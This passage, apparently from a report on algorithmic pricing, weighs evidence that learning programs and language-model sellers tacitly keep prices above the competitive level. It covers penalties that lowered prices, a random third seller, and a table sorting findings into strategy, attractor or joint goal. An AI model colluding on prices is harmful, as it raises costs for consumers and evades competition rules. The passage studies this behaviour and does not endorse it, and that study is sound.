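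The deductions shrank as prices approached the competitive level. In the last 50 periods they took about 4.7 per cent of gross profit, and prices stayed only about 2.5 per cent above the competitive level. Prices did not climb back as the deductions shrank, but the deductions shrank because prices had fallen, and would have grown again if prices had risen. If a regulator ended the policy, the original incentives would return, and high prices might return too.

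The fall in price is evidence against the sellers having a goal of keeping the price high whatever the consequences. But it does not show whether they were seeking the highest combined profit after penalties or each seeking its own profit, because sellers with either goal could have cut their prices.

Adding a third seller that set random prices centred on the old competitive level had an even larger effect. The two language models' prices fell to 1.33 on average, below the new competitive price of about 1.38. Some of this drop came from ordinary competition, since the third seller also took customers.

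### A strategy, a goal or neither

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Many programs learn win-stay lose-shift when there are two prices | A strategy held by each seller |
| High prices depend on memory and patience | A strategy held by each seller, though not one that deters every deviation |
| Notes about price wars raise a language model's price | A strategy held by each seller |
| Prices fall and recover after a forced cut | Neither, because random tables often return too |
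| High prices collapse when programs change partners | An attractor specific to the pair |
| Programs respond to a price rise with a price war | Neither, but it counts against pursuit of combined profit |
| A retrained program exploits its old partner | Neither, but it counts against pursuit of combined profit |
| Penalties lower language models' prices | Neither, because individual and joint profit-seekers could both respond this way |

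None of these findings favours a group goal over the other explanations. To do that, a finding would have to show a seller knowingly giving up some of its own profit, in the long run as well as immediately, to raise the sellers' combined profit. Courthoud's retrained programs instead increased their own profit at the expense of the combined profit as soon as they had learned how.
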